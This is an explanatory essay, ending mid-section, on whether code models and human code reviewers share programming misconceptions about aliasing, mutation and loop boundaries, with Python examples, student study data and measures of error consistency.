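# Do code models and human reviewers share the same programming misconceptions?

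## What would it mean for a person and a model to share a misconception?

Programmers repeatedly lose track of which names refer to the same data, overlook that an operation changes data in place, and start or stop a loop one step off. Researchers in computing education have studied these mistakes for decades, mostly in students. Language models now write a large share of new software, and people review much of that code. If models make the same mistakes as people, a reviewer might approve a faulty line because they hold the same false belief that would make it look correct.

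How likely that is depends partly on how closely human and model errors match. They can match in several senses, some much easier to establish than others.

### Three short programs

The three Python programs below run without an error message, but each prints something that a reader with a misconception would not expect.

```python
a = [1, 2, 3]
b = a
b.append(4)
print(a)
```

Python prints `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. The second line makes `b` another name for the same list, which is called aliasing, rather than a copy, so the 4 added through `b` also appears in `a`. A reader who thinks that `b = a` makes a copy predicts `[1, 2, 3]`. *A Curated Inventory of Programming Language Misconceptions* (Chiodini, Moreno Santos and colleagues, 2021) records the same belief about JavaScript as "objects are assigned by value".

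```python
nums = [2, 4, 5]
for n in nums:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        nums.remove(n)
print(nums)
```

This code is meant to delete the even numbers. A mistaken reader predicts `[5]`, but Python prints `[4, 5]`. The difference comes from mutation, which means changing an existing variable or data structure in place. The loop tracks its position in the list. At the first position it finds 2 and removes it, which shifts the 4 into that position. The loop then moves to the second position, which now holds 5, so it never examines the 4. The mistaken reader assumes that the loop works through the list as it stood at the start.

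The third example, slightly shortened here, comes from *McMining* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2026), a paper on detecting misconceptions in students' code. The example code should compute a factorial, which for 4 is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

```python
def factorial(n):
    fact = 1
    for i in range(n):
        fact = fact * i
    return fact
print(factorial(4))
```

The code prints `0`. In Python, `range(4)` produces 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the first multiplication makes the result 0, and it stays 0. A reader who believes that `range(n)` runs from 1 to n predicts `24`. The code has an off-by-one error, which means a boundary is wrong by one position. Here both ends of the range are one too low. The correct loop uses `range(1, n + 1)`.

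### Where a faulty line comes from

A misconception is a stable false belief about how a program or a language construct behaves, and it leads to predictable wrong answers. Someone who thinks that assignment copies a list in Python, for example, will make the same mistake across similar programs. Chiodini and colleagues count a statement as a programming language misconception only if the language's syntax and semantics are enough to disprove it. This excludes opinions such as "JavaScript is better than Java" and ties every misconception to a particular language. Assignment does copy an array in Swift, so someone with the false belief about Python may be applying correct knowledge of another language.

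Not everyone agrees that a misconception has to be stable. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026) argues that beginners often hold fragile ideas, put together to try to make sense of a program. That is probably true of many students, but a belief that changes from one program to the next is little help in predicting the next answer. Comparing people and models requires such predictions, so the narrower meaning, which covers only stable beliefs, is more useful here.

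A slip is an error by someone who knows the rule but fails to apply it. The distinction comes from psychology. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) explains that slips occur "in the presence of correct and complete knowledge". Misreading a requirement is another kind of error, in which the programmer understands the language and writes the code they intended, but misunderstands what the code is supposed to do.

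The same line of code can come from a misconception, a slip, or a misunderstanding of the task. Suppose the task is to keep a backup of a list before changing it, and the programmer writes `b = a`. They may believe that assignment copies the list. They may know that they need `a.copy()` but have had a lapse of attention. Or they may have thought the task called for two names for the same list, in which case `b = a` is correct for the task as they understood it.

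A bug need not reveal a false belief. Al-Hossami and Bunescu note that the programmer in their factorial example may know what `range(n)` produces and have typed `i` where they meant `i + 1`. A student may also hold a false belief that breaks nothing, such as that every local variable must have a one-letter name. Other false beliefs lead to code that happens to give the right output on the available tests.

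This should make us a little suspicious of misconception counts based on finished code. According to *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), Ettles and colleagues sorted the logic errors in 15,000 code fragments into flawed algorithms, misread problems and misconceptions. They found that misconceptions were the most common source, though some of the errors they counted as misconceptions were presumably slips.

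Inferring a belief from code is hard even with several programs by the same person, although a belief should recur across them and a slip mostly should not. Al-Hossami and Bunescu had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plant misconceptions in correct solutions, then asked several models to name the belief behind each set of four to eight programs. The best result was 81.4% accuracy, from the same Claude model that had planted the misconceptions. Reading a whole set at once beat reading the programs one by one and taking the most common diagnosis in only three of the six configurations. On sets of entirely correct code, the best system was right only 59.3% of the time, reporting a misconception in about four sets out of ten.

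### Who writes the code and who checks it

A code model is a language model that people use to write, explain or review programs. It produces code in small units called tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At every step the model uses the request and the code so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Training shapes those probabilities, first on large amounts of existing text and code, and later by rewarding good results, such as programs that pass their tests. A model can easily learn human errors because human code contains them, though rewarding programs that pass tests discourages the errors that tests can catch. Generating code this way does not involve running it, but a coding agent has tools to edit files, run programs and revise its work. An agent that ran the factorial program on 4 would get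 0 and could repair the loop. *When AI builds itself*, an account by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traces the change from chatbots whose snippets people pasted into their editors to agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

A code reviewer is someone other than the author who examines a proposed change before it joins the main program. The reviewer usually sees the added and deleted lines side by side, compares what the new code does with what it is supposed to do, and approves the change or sends it back with comments. Reviewers can run the code, but much of the job is code tracing, which means predicting a program's output or state without running it. The three programs above test that skill. Reviewers are also short of time. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company had grown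 200% in a year, and that customers say many changes are skimmed rather than read closely. The page advertises an automated reviewer, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the problem.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. For instance, a second model might criticise the first one's code, two models might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, or a supervisor might split a large job into pieces small enough to verify. In each case, another judge, human or machine, checks the work before it is accepted. That judge helps to the extent that it catches errors the others miss, so one that misses all the same errors adds very little, however accurate it is on average.

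The amount of code that needs such checking has grown quickly. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cites Anthropic's October 2026 stock market filing, which reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while its engineers increasingly "direct and review". Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The filing does not define a contribution or say how much of this code is used without human changes, so 90% is not the share of code that people merely approve. Still, reviewing has become a larger part of the work. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that, according to the team behind the company's coding agent, nobody keeps a complete picture of its codebase in their head.

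### Three tests of sharing

Saying that a person and a model share their errors could mean at least three things. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) discusses a measure for each. They worked with images and video, but the ideas carry over to code fairly easily.

A person and a model might share a misconception in the sense that people and models make the same kinds of error in similar proportions. For example, 30% of students' wrong answers might involve aliasing, and 30% of a model's might too. Catalogues of student misconceptions supply the categories. This is the easiest test to pass, and also the easiest to run because it needs only two sets of totals. Researchers can therefore compare a new model with an old classroom study even if the individual answers are no longer available. But the students and the model could pass this test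 without ever failing on the same program.

**Errors on the same cases.** Here the person and the model answer the same questions, and we count how often both are wrong. Some overlap will happen by luck. Say each gets 80 of 100 tracing questions right. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, we would expect both to be wrong on about 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 questions. If they are both wrong on 12, something connects them, and the excess over chance is what researchers call error correlation. One common measure, error consistency, takes the share of questions on which the two are both right or both wrong and corrects it for chance:

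error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In this invented example, the person and the model are both right on 72 of 100 questions and both wrong on 12, so the observed share of agreement is 0.84. The share expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The formula gives 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means they get exactly the same questions wrong.

Failing the same questions is not quite strong evidence of a shared misconception, because some questions are hard and two parties can fail them for unrelated reasons. Xu and colleagues imagine two image classifiers of nearly equal accuracy, one of which labels bears as cats while the other labels them as books. Error consistency does not distinguish this pair from one in which both classifiers label bears as cats.

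**The same wrong answer on the same case.** The third test counts how often the person and the model give the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong, again correcting for chance. Xu and colleagues call their version misclassification agreement, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses it to compare human and machine errors. The test is more informative when a wrong option matches a specific misconception. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Bauer, 2026) presents a program that checks whether a list is non-empty `and` whether its first element is 1. The list is empty, so Python stops at the first condition and the program prints "safe". One of the wrong options is an `IndexError`, an error message about a missing element, which a student would expect if they thought Python always evaluates both sides of an `and`. Choosing that option is much better evidence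 of the belief than just getting the question wrong.

Even the third test can mislead. As Xu and colleagues point out, two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding, or both may have misread an ambiguous question, as with the misread requirement above.

### Missing the error is a separate question

All three tests compare answers that two parties give independently, but a reviewer sees the author's code, often with comments and passing tests, before deciding whether to accept it. The danger is false agreement, in which two judges both accept something false.

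A reviewer can miss an error without sharing the belief behind it. *Automated Identification of Logical Errors in Programs* (2025) notes that novices' misunderstandings often escape instructors, who presumably know the language well, and links this to the "expert blind spot". A reviewer who does share the false belief may still catch the error by running the program and seeing the wrong output. Evidence that people and models make similar errors is therefore a reason to worry about review, but measuring how many errors get through requires observing people as they review code.

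### The factorial program under the tests

Suppose a person and a model each predict what `factorial(4)` prints. Their answers depend on what they take `range(4)` to produce. Their predictions for a second program that adds up those numbers, `print(sum(range(4)))`, help distinguish the possibilities.

| Belief about `range(4)` | Predicts for `factorial(4)` | Predicts for `sum(range(4))` |
|---|---|---|
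| 0, 1, 2, 3 (correct) | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 10 |

If the person gets `factorial(4)` wrong and the model gets some other loop wrong, the two may pass only the first test. If the person predicts 24 and the model predicts 6, both are wrong on the same case, which counts towards the second test, but they hold different beliefs. If both predict 24, the case also counts towards the third test. Someone who holds the last belief in the table gets the factorial question right by accident, and only their answer to the sum question shows the mistake.

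Together, the two programs separate all four beliefs, so they make a decent short exam for a person, but it is less clear that they do for a model. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a small number of structured ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A model's errors may not have this structure. The seven models tested in the paper defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed to produce a correct example about 40% of the time. Those models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the problem of inferring beliefs from exam answers remains. A model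 could answer both `range` questions correctly and still write the faulty loop, and it would be a stretch to call that a belief about `range`.

Now suppose the model wrote the factorial function and a person is reviewing it. A reviewer who thinks `range(n)` runs from 1 to n will find the loop correct and approve it, unless they run it. A reviewer who knows `range` well may skim the line and approve it too. A reviewer who thinks `range(4)` runs from 0 to 4 is wrong about Python but can still catch the bug, because they also expect the loop to multiply by zero.

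## What do beginners get wrong about aliasing, mutation and boundaries?

The four beliefs about `range(4)` in the table above are only possibilities. Researchers find out which false beliefs students actually hold by giving them programs to trace, talking to them as they work, or searching large collections of their code.

A tracing question reveals only what its author thought to ask, and experts often fail to imagine what confuses a learner. Interviews let students explain their thinking, but they take hours, so the samples are small. Mining code reaches far more people. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Rogalska et al., 2024) describes a study by Altadmri and Brown that counted 18 kinds of mistake across 37 million student attempts to compile Java code. Mismatched parentheses made up 33.1% of the mistakes.

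Two of the 18 kinds are related to aliasing and mutation. Comparing strings with `==` accounted for 5.1%. In Java, `==` tests whether two names refer to the same object, so two separate strings with identical text can fail the test. Ignoring a method's return value also accounted for 5.1%. A student might do this because they think the method changes the data in place, or because they forgot to store the result. The code is the same in both cases, so mining can't distinguish them, which is its main drawback.

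### The progmiscon.org inventory

Chiodini and colleagues relied mostly on what students said. Their inventory, progmiscon.org, held 198 misconceptions about Java, JavaScript and Python when they described it in 2021. They gathered the first ones over 15 years of teaching an undergraduate course. Later they added material from a graduate course and from 38 hours of video in which student volunteers demonstrated what they had learned. They also had students write down what they remembered from a textbook chapter, and looked for false statements in what they wrote.

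Each entry has a name (such as AssignmentCopiesObject), a one-sentence statement of the false belief, and a correction. Many also list symptoms to look for in code, or explain why the belief could be useful, for instance because it is true in another language.

Two of the authors separately checked whether a language's syntax and semantics were enough to disprove each entry in their own inventory and two older collections, as their definition requires. They agreed 81% of the time before settling their differences. In their own inventory, 175 of 198 entries passed. The other 23 concerned diagrams and other teaching models, code libraries, or program design. In Juha Sorva's catalogue of published research, 114 of 162 entries passed, and in Colleen Lewis's collection of teaching tips, 26 of 126 did.

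Chiodini and colleagues class off-by-one errors as symptoms, not misconceptions. A faulty loop may be a sign that a student holds the misconception that arrays start at position 1.

An inventory like this is good evidence that a belief exists, but not of how common it is. Some entries are also open to dispute. In the doctoral dissertation *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions*, Lu (2025) suspects that one supposed belief about Python's `return` reflects confusion about the diagrams the researchers used to elicit it. Lu counted 90 misconceptions on the public site. According to the project's own page, Progmiscon, the site shows a subset of the collection, which may explain the gap.

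### Eight misconceptions about shared and changing data

We need tracing questions to measure how common these mistakes are. The dissertation grew partly out of a 2024 paper with the same title, Lu and Krishnamurthi's *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions*. Lu and Krishnamurthi studied rules that Python, Java, JavaScript and many other languages share. They call these rules the Standard Model of Languages (SMoL) and built an online course around them, the SMoL Tutor.

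To avoid depending on experts' imagination, the researchers had students write small, "interesting" programs. Other students predicted the results and explained their reasoning. If students gave different reasons for the same wrong answer, the researchers revised the program to separate those reasons. This work led to three quizzes with 37 programs, and then to the Tutor with 89.

The programs below are Python versions of theirs. In the first three, the mistaken student expects a copy where Python shares a single list.

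```python
x = [100]
y = x
x[0] = 200
print(y)
```

Python prints `[200]`. A student who thinks that assignment copies the list predicts `[100]`.

```python
x = [1, 0]
def f(y):
    y[0] = 173
f(x)
print(x)
```

Python prints `[173, 0]`. If calling a function copied the list, the change would stay inside the function and the output would be `[1, 0]`.

```python
v = [1, 2, 3, 4]
vv = [v, v]
vv[1][0] = 100
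print(vv)
```

Here `vv` holds the same list twice, so Python prints `[[100, 2, 3, 4], [100, 2, 3, 4]]`. A student who thinks Python copies a list when storing it inside another list would predict `[[1, 2, 3, 4], [100, 2, 3, 4]]`.

Some students make the opposite mistake and expect two variables to stay linked when they do not. Running `x[0] = 200` changes the list itself, so the change is visible through every variable that refers to that list. But `x = 0` only makes `x` refer to something else and doesn't affect other variables.

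```python
x = 12
y = x
x = 0
print(x, y)
```

Python prints `0 12`. A student who thinks that `y = x` ties the two variables together predicts `0 0`.

```python
x = 12
def set_and_return(y):
    y = 0
    return x
print(set_and_return(x))
```

Python prints `12`. A student who thinks that `y` becomes another name for the variable `x` during the call predicts `0`.

```python
x = 3
v = [1, 2, x]
x = 4
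print(v)
```

Python prints `[1, 2, 3]` because the list received the value 3 and has no connection to the variable `x`. A student who thinks the list is connected to `x` predicts `[1, 2, 4]`.

The last two misconceptions are about what a change can affect. In the next program, `lambda` creates a function that adds `x` to its input.

```python
x = 1
f = lambda y: x + y
x = 2
print(f(x))
```

Python looks up `x` when the function runs, so it adds 2 and 2 and prints `4`. A student who thinks the function stored the old value of `x` predicts `3`.

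```python
x = [1, 0, 2]
x[1] = x
print(len(x))
```

Python prints `3`. The list now contains itself, which is odd but legal. A student who thinks this is impossible predicts an error.

The table shows how often students gave the answer that each misconception predicts. The figures come from the Tutor, except those for storing a list in a list, which come from the earlier quizzes.

| False belief | Name in the study | Gave the predicted wrong answer | Correct |
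|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment copies a list | DefsCopyStructs | 67% | 30% |
| A function call copies a list | CallsCopyStructs | 10% | 90% |
| Storing a list in a list copies it | StructsCopyStructs | 26% | 62% |
| Assignment links two variables | DefByRef | 12% | 85% |
| A function call links two variables | CallByRef | 10% | 78% |
| Storing a variable in a list links them | StructByRef | 24% | 67% |
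| A function stores old values of outside variables | DeepClosure | 10% | 86% |
| A list cannot contain itself | NoCircularity | 14% | 76% |

These students had chosen a course on programming languages at a selective American university, and most were in their third or fourth year of a computer science degree, so they were not really beginners. Students in their first course might well do worse.

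The 67% does not mean that two thirds of these students thought lists are always copied. A student who thought so would also have got the function-call question wrong, and only 10% did. Part of the gap may be due to teaching, because the Tutor corrects each wrong answer before moving on. But the rates also varied in the quizzes, which gave no feedback until the end. In the quizzes, 36% of students expected a copy when a second name was given to a list inside a local block, compared with 26% for the list of lists and 50% on a harder question that stored a pair inside itself.

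Students' beliefs therefore seem to be narrower or less stable than the misconceptions' names suggest. Lu later put most of the questions in random order and still found that students were more likely to show a given misconception on some programs than on others. Lu and Krishnamurthi also cite a study that asked people how a programming language should behave and found that individuals often contradicted themselves.

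### Other groups of students

Lu and Krishnamurthi repeated the test with 12 students at a large public university that serves many Hispanic students, and with anonymous visitors to a textbook's website, of whom 597 started the first module and 103 reached the last. They ranked the questions by the share of people who answered correctly, and both groups' rankings resembled the original class's, so the groups found similar questions hard. Lu and Krishnamurthi acknowledge that the groups could still have given different wrong answers.

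Lu has better evidence on wrong answers, from 241 students at four institutions in the United States, Belgium and Sweden. At three of the institutions, students answered between 77% and 87% of the tracing questions correctly, and at least about three quarters of the wrong answers matched a misconception on Lu's list. At the fourth, most wrong answers did not match any, but that group had only 13 students.

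The match rate is high partly because of how Lu and Krishnamurthi chose the questions. They kept programs that students had got wrong in recognisable ways and discarded others that were merely confusing. We should not expect three quarters of the errors in ordinary programming to be explained so neatly.

### Misconceptions as interpreters

Matching an answer to a belief is harder than it looks. Consider this program from the quizzes:

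```python
x = 12
def f(x):
    x = 0
f(x)
print(x)
```

Python prints `12`, but 31% of students answered `0`. Lu and Krishnamurthi first took this to mean that students thought the call linked the two variables. But students would also answer `0` if they thought a program could have only one variable called `x`, so that the function overwrites it.

They caught the ambiguity by writing a "misinterpreter" for each misconception. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and a misinterpreter follows the language's rules except for one deliberate error, such as copying a list at every assignment. Running a question through all of them gives the answer each misconception would lead to, much like the `range` table, which was worked out by hand.

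In symbols, let *R*(*p*) be the correct output of program *p*, and *M*ᵢ(*p*) the output under misconception *i*. The program can diagnose misconception *i* if

*M*ᵢ(*p*) ≠ *R*(*p*), and *M*ⱼ(*p*) ≠ *M*ᵢ(*p*) for every other misconception *j*.

The program above fails the second condition. Renaming the function's parameter to `y` fixes it, because a student who believes in a single `x` would then predict 12. Many of the Tutor's questions had similar problems. Only 40 of the 71 eligible ones had a wrong answer that pointed to exactly one misconception. Two specialists had written or selected these short programs to diagnose misconceptions, so a bug in ordinary code is probably even more ambiguous.

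Misinterpreters also cover only the beliefs that someone has thought of. Lu describes a question about counters:

```python
def foo():
    n = 0
    def bar():
        nonlocal n
        n = n + 1
        return n
    return bar
f = foo()
g = foo()
print(f(), g(), f())
```

Each call to `foo` creates a separate counter, so Python prints `1 1 2`. Some students answered `1 1 1`, and the Tutor told them they had probably thought that the function stored the old value of `n`. Of these, 23 replied that this was not what they had thought, and eight gave a meaningful explanation. Four of the eight seemed to think instead that calling `f` ran the whole of `foo` again and reset `n` to 0, which also gives `1 1 1`.

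Wrong tracing answers can also be slips. On another question, a student chose a wrong answer, but when the Tutor asked for a reason, the student wrote that the answer was wrong and explained why.

### Where loops over arrays go wrong

The most detailed student data on boundaries come from Rigby, Denny and Luxton-Reilly, who studied more than 22,000 submissions by 900 students to four C programming problems that involved looping over an array. MacNeil and colleagues, who later asked GPT-4 to imitate the students' bugs, report how the off-by-one errors divided into four categories. The loops in the table are illustrations for a four-element array, whose elements C numbers 0 to 3.

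| Error | Share of off-by-one errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end | 64.65% | `for (i = 0; i <= 4; i++)` |
| Misses the first element | 20.94% | `for (i = 1; i < 4; i++)` |
| Misses the last element | 7.51% | `for (i = 0; i < 3; i++)` |
| Reads before the start | 6.90% | `for (i = 3; i >= -1; i--)` |

The three parts inside the brackets are the starting position, the condition for continuing, and the step. The percentages add up to 100, so they describe the mix of off-by-one errors, not the share of students or submissions with such an error.

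Students who read past the end of an array probably don't do so mainly because they believe positions run from 1 to the array's length, as in ordinary counting. For a four-element array, a student with that belief would write `for (i = 1; i <= 4; i++)`, which reads past the end and also misses the first element. If this were the main cause, the two errors should be about equally common, assuming the researchers recorded both whenever a program contained both, but reading past the end was about three times as common.

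Some beginners believe that an array's indices run from 0 to its length, inclusive. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues recorded this misconception in 2010, and it appears in a set of reading notes on their work, *Identifying student misconceptions of programming* (2019). A loop based on this belief reads past the end of the array but does not skip the first element.

But a student could produce the same pattern without any false belief about arrays. Typing `<=` instead of `<` is an easy slip. C also does not check array boundaries as a program runs, so reading past the end may go unnoticed, whereas Python would stop with an error. A loop with the usual bounds can also read past the end if its body uses the next element. For example, a program that compares each element of a four-element array with the next might correctly visit positions 0 to 3 for most tasks, but here it would try to compare position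 3 with position 4, which does not exist.

### Do most bugs come from misconceptions at all?

In 1986 Jim Spohrer and Elliot Soloway argued that most novice bugs do not come from misconceptions about language constructs, such as loops or assignments. They studied 101 types of bug in students' solutions to three programming problems, and examined three common ones in detail. One clearly came from a misconception about a construct, one clearly did not, and the third was hard to call. They concluded that many bugs come from difficulty in putting the pieces of a program together. In a companion article, *Novice mistakes*, they agreed with the common opinion that a few types account for a large share of all bugs, but rejected another, that most bugs stem from misconceptions about constructs.

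It is easy to see how this could happen with aliasing. Suppose a student wants to keep a record of some old scores:

```python
scores = [70, 85]
old = scores
scores = [75, 85]
print(old)
```

This works and prints `[70, 85]` because the third line creates a new list. Later the student replaces that line with `scores[0] = 75`, and the program prints `[75, 85]`, so the record is lost. Each piece of code made sense when the student wrote it, and the student may know exactly how aliasing works. The mistake was not checking whether the two pieces worked together.

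I would not take the 1986 result as an estimate of how many bugs come from misconceptions today.

The students were writing Pascal, where assigning one array to another copies it, so the most common error in the SMoL Tutor would have been correct. They also solved only three introductory problems, which probably gave them few chances to make mistakes with shared data. The later count by Ettles and colleagues had the opposite result, ranking misconceptions first among the sources of logic errors.

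The objection also applies much more to writing programs than to reading them. In a tracing question, someone else has already put the pieces together, and the student only has to work out what they do. *Learning and Teaching Programming* (Robins, Rountree and Rountree, 2003) distinguishes between knowing how a loop works and using one appropriately, and quotes a review that found very little correspondence between the ability to write programs and the ability to read them. The objection therefore does little to weaken the SMoL results, but it matters more for the array results, which come from code that students wrote.

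A student can write a bug because of a false belief or by accident. Suppose 5% of students think that array indexes run from 0 through the array's length, and always write `<=` in their loops as a result. Suppose 10% of the others write `<=` by accident in any given loop. Out of 1,000 students, 50 would have the bug in that loop because of the belief and 95 because of a slip, so only about a third of the students with the bug would hold the false belief.

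A second loop from each student would make it much easier to tell the belief from a slip. All 50 believers would repeat the error, but if slips are independent, only about 10 of the other 950 students would make it twice. About 84% of the students who got both loops wrong would therefore hold the belief. With one submission per student, the bug would be weak evidence of the belief, even in a very large sample.

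Seeing the same error repeatedly helps less with the problem that Spohrer and Soloway identified. A student who habitually writes a loop and then adds a comparison with the next element may read past the end every time, despite knowing where the array ends. A teacher could check for a false belief by asking for the last valid index in an array of four elements. A student with the misconception would answer 4 instead of 3.

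## Which of these errors persist among experienced programmers?

Reviewers have usually been programming for years, so a student's false belief matters for code review only if it persists that long. Most of the students in the original SMoL class were near the end of a computer science degree, which suggests that some false beliefs last a while. The evidence on working programmers is less complete, and it covers mutation far better than aliasing.

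### Aliasing among advanced students

Some years before the SMoL Tutor, a Brown University study, *Student Understanding of Aliasing and Procedure Calls* (Tunnell Wilson, Krishnamurthi and Fisler, 2017), quizzed two classes at a selective American university. The advanced class, which answered questions in Java, was mostly third- and fourth-year students, with some master's and PhD students. All knew some Java, and most had worked as programmers, at least during summer internships.

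Here is one of the questions, rewritten in Python. Each `Employee` object holds a name and a rate of pay.

```python
def f(e1, e2):
    e1 = e2
    e1.pay = 12

abel = Employee("Abel", 7)
betty = Employee("Betty", 10)
f(abel, betty)
print(abel.pay, betty.pay)
```

Python prints `7 12`. Inside the function, `e1` first refers to Abel's record. The line `e1 = e2` makes it refer to Betty's record instead, so Betty gets the raise. A student who thinks that `e1` is another name for the variable `abel` predicts `12 12`, because the assignment would then make `abel` refer to Betty's record too.

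The class took one quiz early in the semester and a nearly identical one at the end, and 32 students took both.

| What the code does | Wrong at the start | Wrong at the end | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns a new record to a parameter | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Reassigns a parameter, then changes the record (above) | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Changes a record stored inside another object | 9 | 1 | 0 |

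Half the class missed at least one of these questions at the start. The instructor then taught aliasing explicitly, which nearly eliminated errors on the last question but helped much less with the other two. Students who missed a question both before and after the lessons typically chose the same wrong answer each time. That is roughly what we would expect from a stable false belief, though only a handful of students did this.

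These students usually mistook the parameter for another name for the caller's variable, whereas the most common mistake in the SMoL Tutor was the opposite, to expect a copy. In the first Java quiz, nine of the ten wrong answers to the first question and six of the ten to the second reflected this belief that the parameter is another name for the variable. A reviewer who shares it might approve a `reset` function that assigns a new record to its parameter, which leaves the caller's record unchanged.

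The other class was an accelerated introductory course taught in Pyret, a language designed for teaching. Only six of its 42 students missed the question about Abel and Betty on the first quiz, and two missed it on the last. These students took their first quiz right after a lesson on mutation, so the results don't show that experience makes people worse. On the question about a record inside another object, their wrong answers rose from six to nine by the end of the course.

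Tunnell Wilson and colleagues also tried to infer what the advanced students believed from their written explanations, but couldn't agree on how to classify the explanations. Students used phrases containing "reference" to justify both right and wrong answers. Asking them to pick a diagram of the computer's memory did not help much either. Four of the nine who picked an incorrect diagram had answered every question on the first quiz correctly.

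### Mutation hidden inside expressions

Research on atoms of confusion provides more evidence about mutation. These atoms are small, valid code patterns that experiments have shown to make programmers misread a program. In *Atoms of Confusion*, Gopstein (2017) defines confusion as believing that code "will behave differently than it actually does" when a computer runs it. This definition covers both misconceptions and slips.

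In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues searched for confusing code patterns in winning entries to a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs. Two researchers listed 19 patterns they both found confusing. For each pattern, the team wrote three short programs that contained it and paired each with a program that did the same thing without it. They then asked 73 people to predict the programs' outputs. Comparing the paired programs helps separate the effect of the pattern from the difficulty of the calculation, since some calculations are hard to follow even when written clearly.

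Fifteen of the 19 patterns caused significantly more errors than their clean versions. The worst was `printf("%d", 013)`, which prints 11 because C reads a number with a leading zero in base 8. The share of correct answers was 60 percentage points higher when the program used `11` instead. That error involves an obscure rule of notation rather than shared data or loops, but several of the other bad patterns involve a mutation that is easy to miss inside a larger expression.

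The table lists the main errors. An effect size of 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large. The error counts come from *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021), a Java replication with 132 computer science students, many in their first year.

| Pattern | Example | Effect size in C | Wrong in Java | Wrong in Java, clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment as value | `V1 = V2 = 3` | 0.42 | not tested | not tested |
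| Logic as control flow | `V1 && F2()` | 0.41 | 22 of 27 | 8 of 28 |
| Post-increment or decrement | `V1 = V2++` | 0.34 | 17 of 31 | 3 of 35 |
| Comma operator | `V3 = (V1 += 1, V1)` | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
| Pre-increment or decrement | `V1 = ++V2` | 0.16 | 17 of 34 | 10 of 37 |

The statement `V1 = V2++` stores the old value of `V2` in `V1`, then adds 1 to `V2`. `V1 = ++V2` adds 1 first, so `V1` gets the new value. Logic as control flow, where a logical operator determines which code runs, is harder to trace. In the C expression `++V1 || ++V2`, `||` means "or", and C evaluates the right side only if the left side is false. If `V1` starts at 1, it becomes 2, which C treats as true, so `V2` does not change.

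Across all 14 patterns in the Java study, students gave 145 wrong answers out of 390 when the code contained the pattern and 55 out of 410 when it did not. Langhout and Aniche report that students were "2.7 up to 56 times more likely" to err on the seven patterns with a significant effect. These figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when errors are common. For post-increment, the odds of a wrong answer were 17 to 14 with the pattern and 3 to 32 without it, a ratio of about 13, but the error rate rose about sixfold, from 9% to 55%. The 56 is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3 to 999.

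The clean version of `V1 = V2++` is `V1 = V2; V2 += 1;`, which still changes `V2`. Students made only three errors in 35 attempts on the clean programs for this pattern, so they could follow the change when it was a separate statement.

On two of the post-increment programs, most of the students' explanations for their wrong answers showed that they had confused post-increment with pre-increment. Others were aware that they didn't know the rule, including one who wrote that they always forget whether `V1++` gives the old or the new value. This is a gap in knowledge rather than a slip or a stable false belief, and such a student could answer differently the next day.

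In *Seeing confusion through a new lens*, da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2023) tested six patterns on 32 Brazilian undergraduates with an average of seven months' experience in Python. The students could keep answering until they got the output right or ran out of time. They did worst on operator precedence, taking an average of 1.62 attempts on expressions such as `a and b or c`, compared with 1.16 when brackets showed the order of evaluation. Python has no `++` operator, and the only pattern that involved updating a variable was `a += 1`. It took 1.13 attempts, compared with 1.20 for `a = a + 1`, but the difference was not significant.

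For numbers, the two forms do the same thing. For lists they do not:

```python
a = [1]
b = a
a += [2]
print(b)
```

If `a = [1]` and `b = a`, then running `a += [2]` followed by `print(b)` prints `[1, 2]`, because `+=` changes the list that both names share. With `a = a + [2]` instead, it prints `[1]`, because that line creates a new list and leaves the old one alone. A test that compares `a += 1` with `a = a + 1` cannot detect the mistaken belief that the two forms are always equivalent, because they give the same result for integers.

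The C patterns also leave out aliasing. Two of them, pointer arithmetic (`"abcdef"+3`) and reversed subscripts (`1["abc"]`), involve memory addresses, but neither involves changing an object that has two names. This omission is probably due to where the researchers looked for patterns. Size doesn't explain it, since the SMoL questions show that an aliasing puzzle can fit in four lines.

Experienced programmers write code with these patterns. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) reports that the 15 confirmed patterns appear about once every 23 lines in 14 major C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel. This rate indicates how often reviewers encounter the patterns, but not how often they misread them. The patterns have also become standard test material. For example, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues used them in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*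 (2025) to compare programmers' brain recordings with a language model's uncertainty.

### Professionals reading the same patterns

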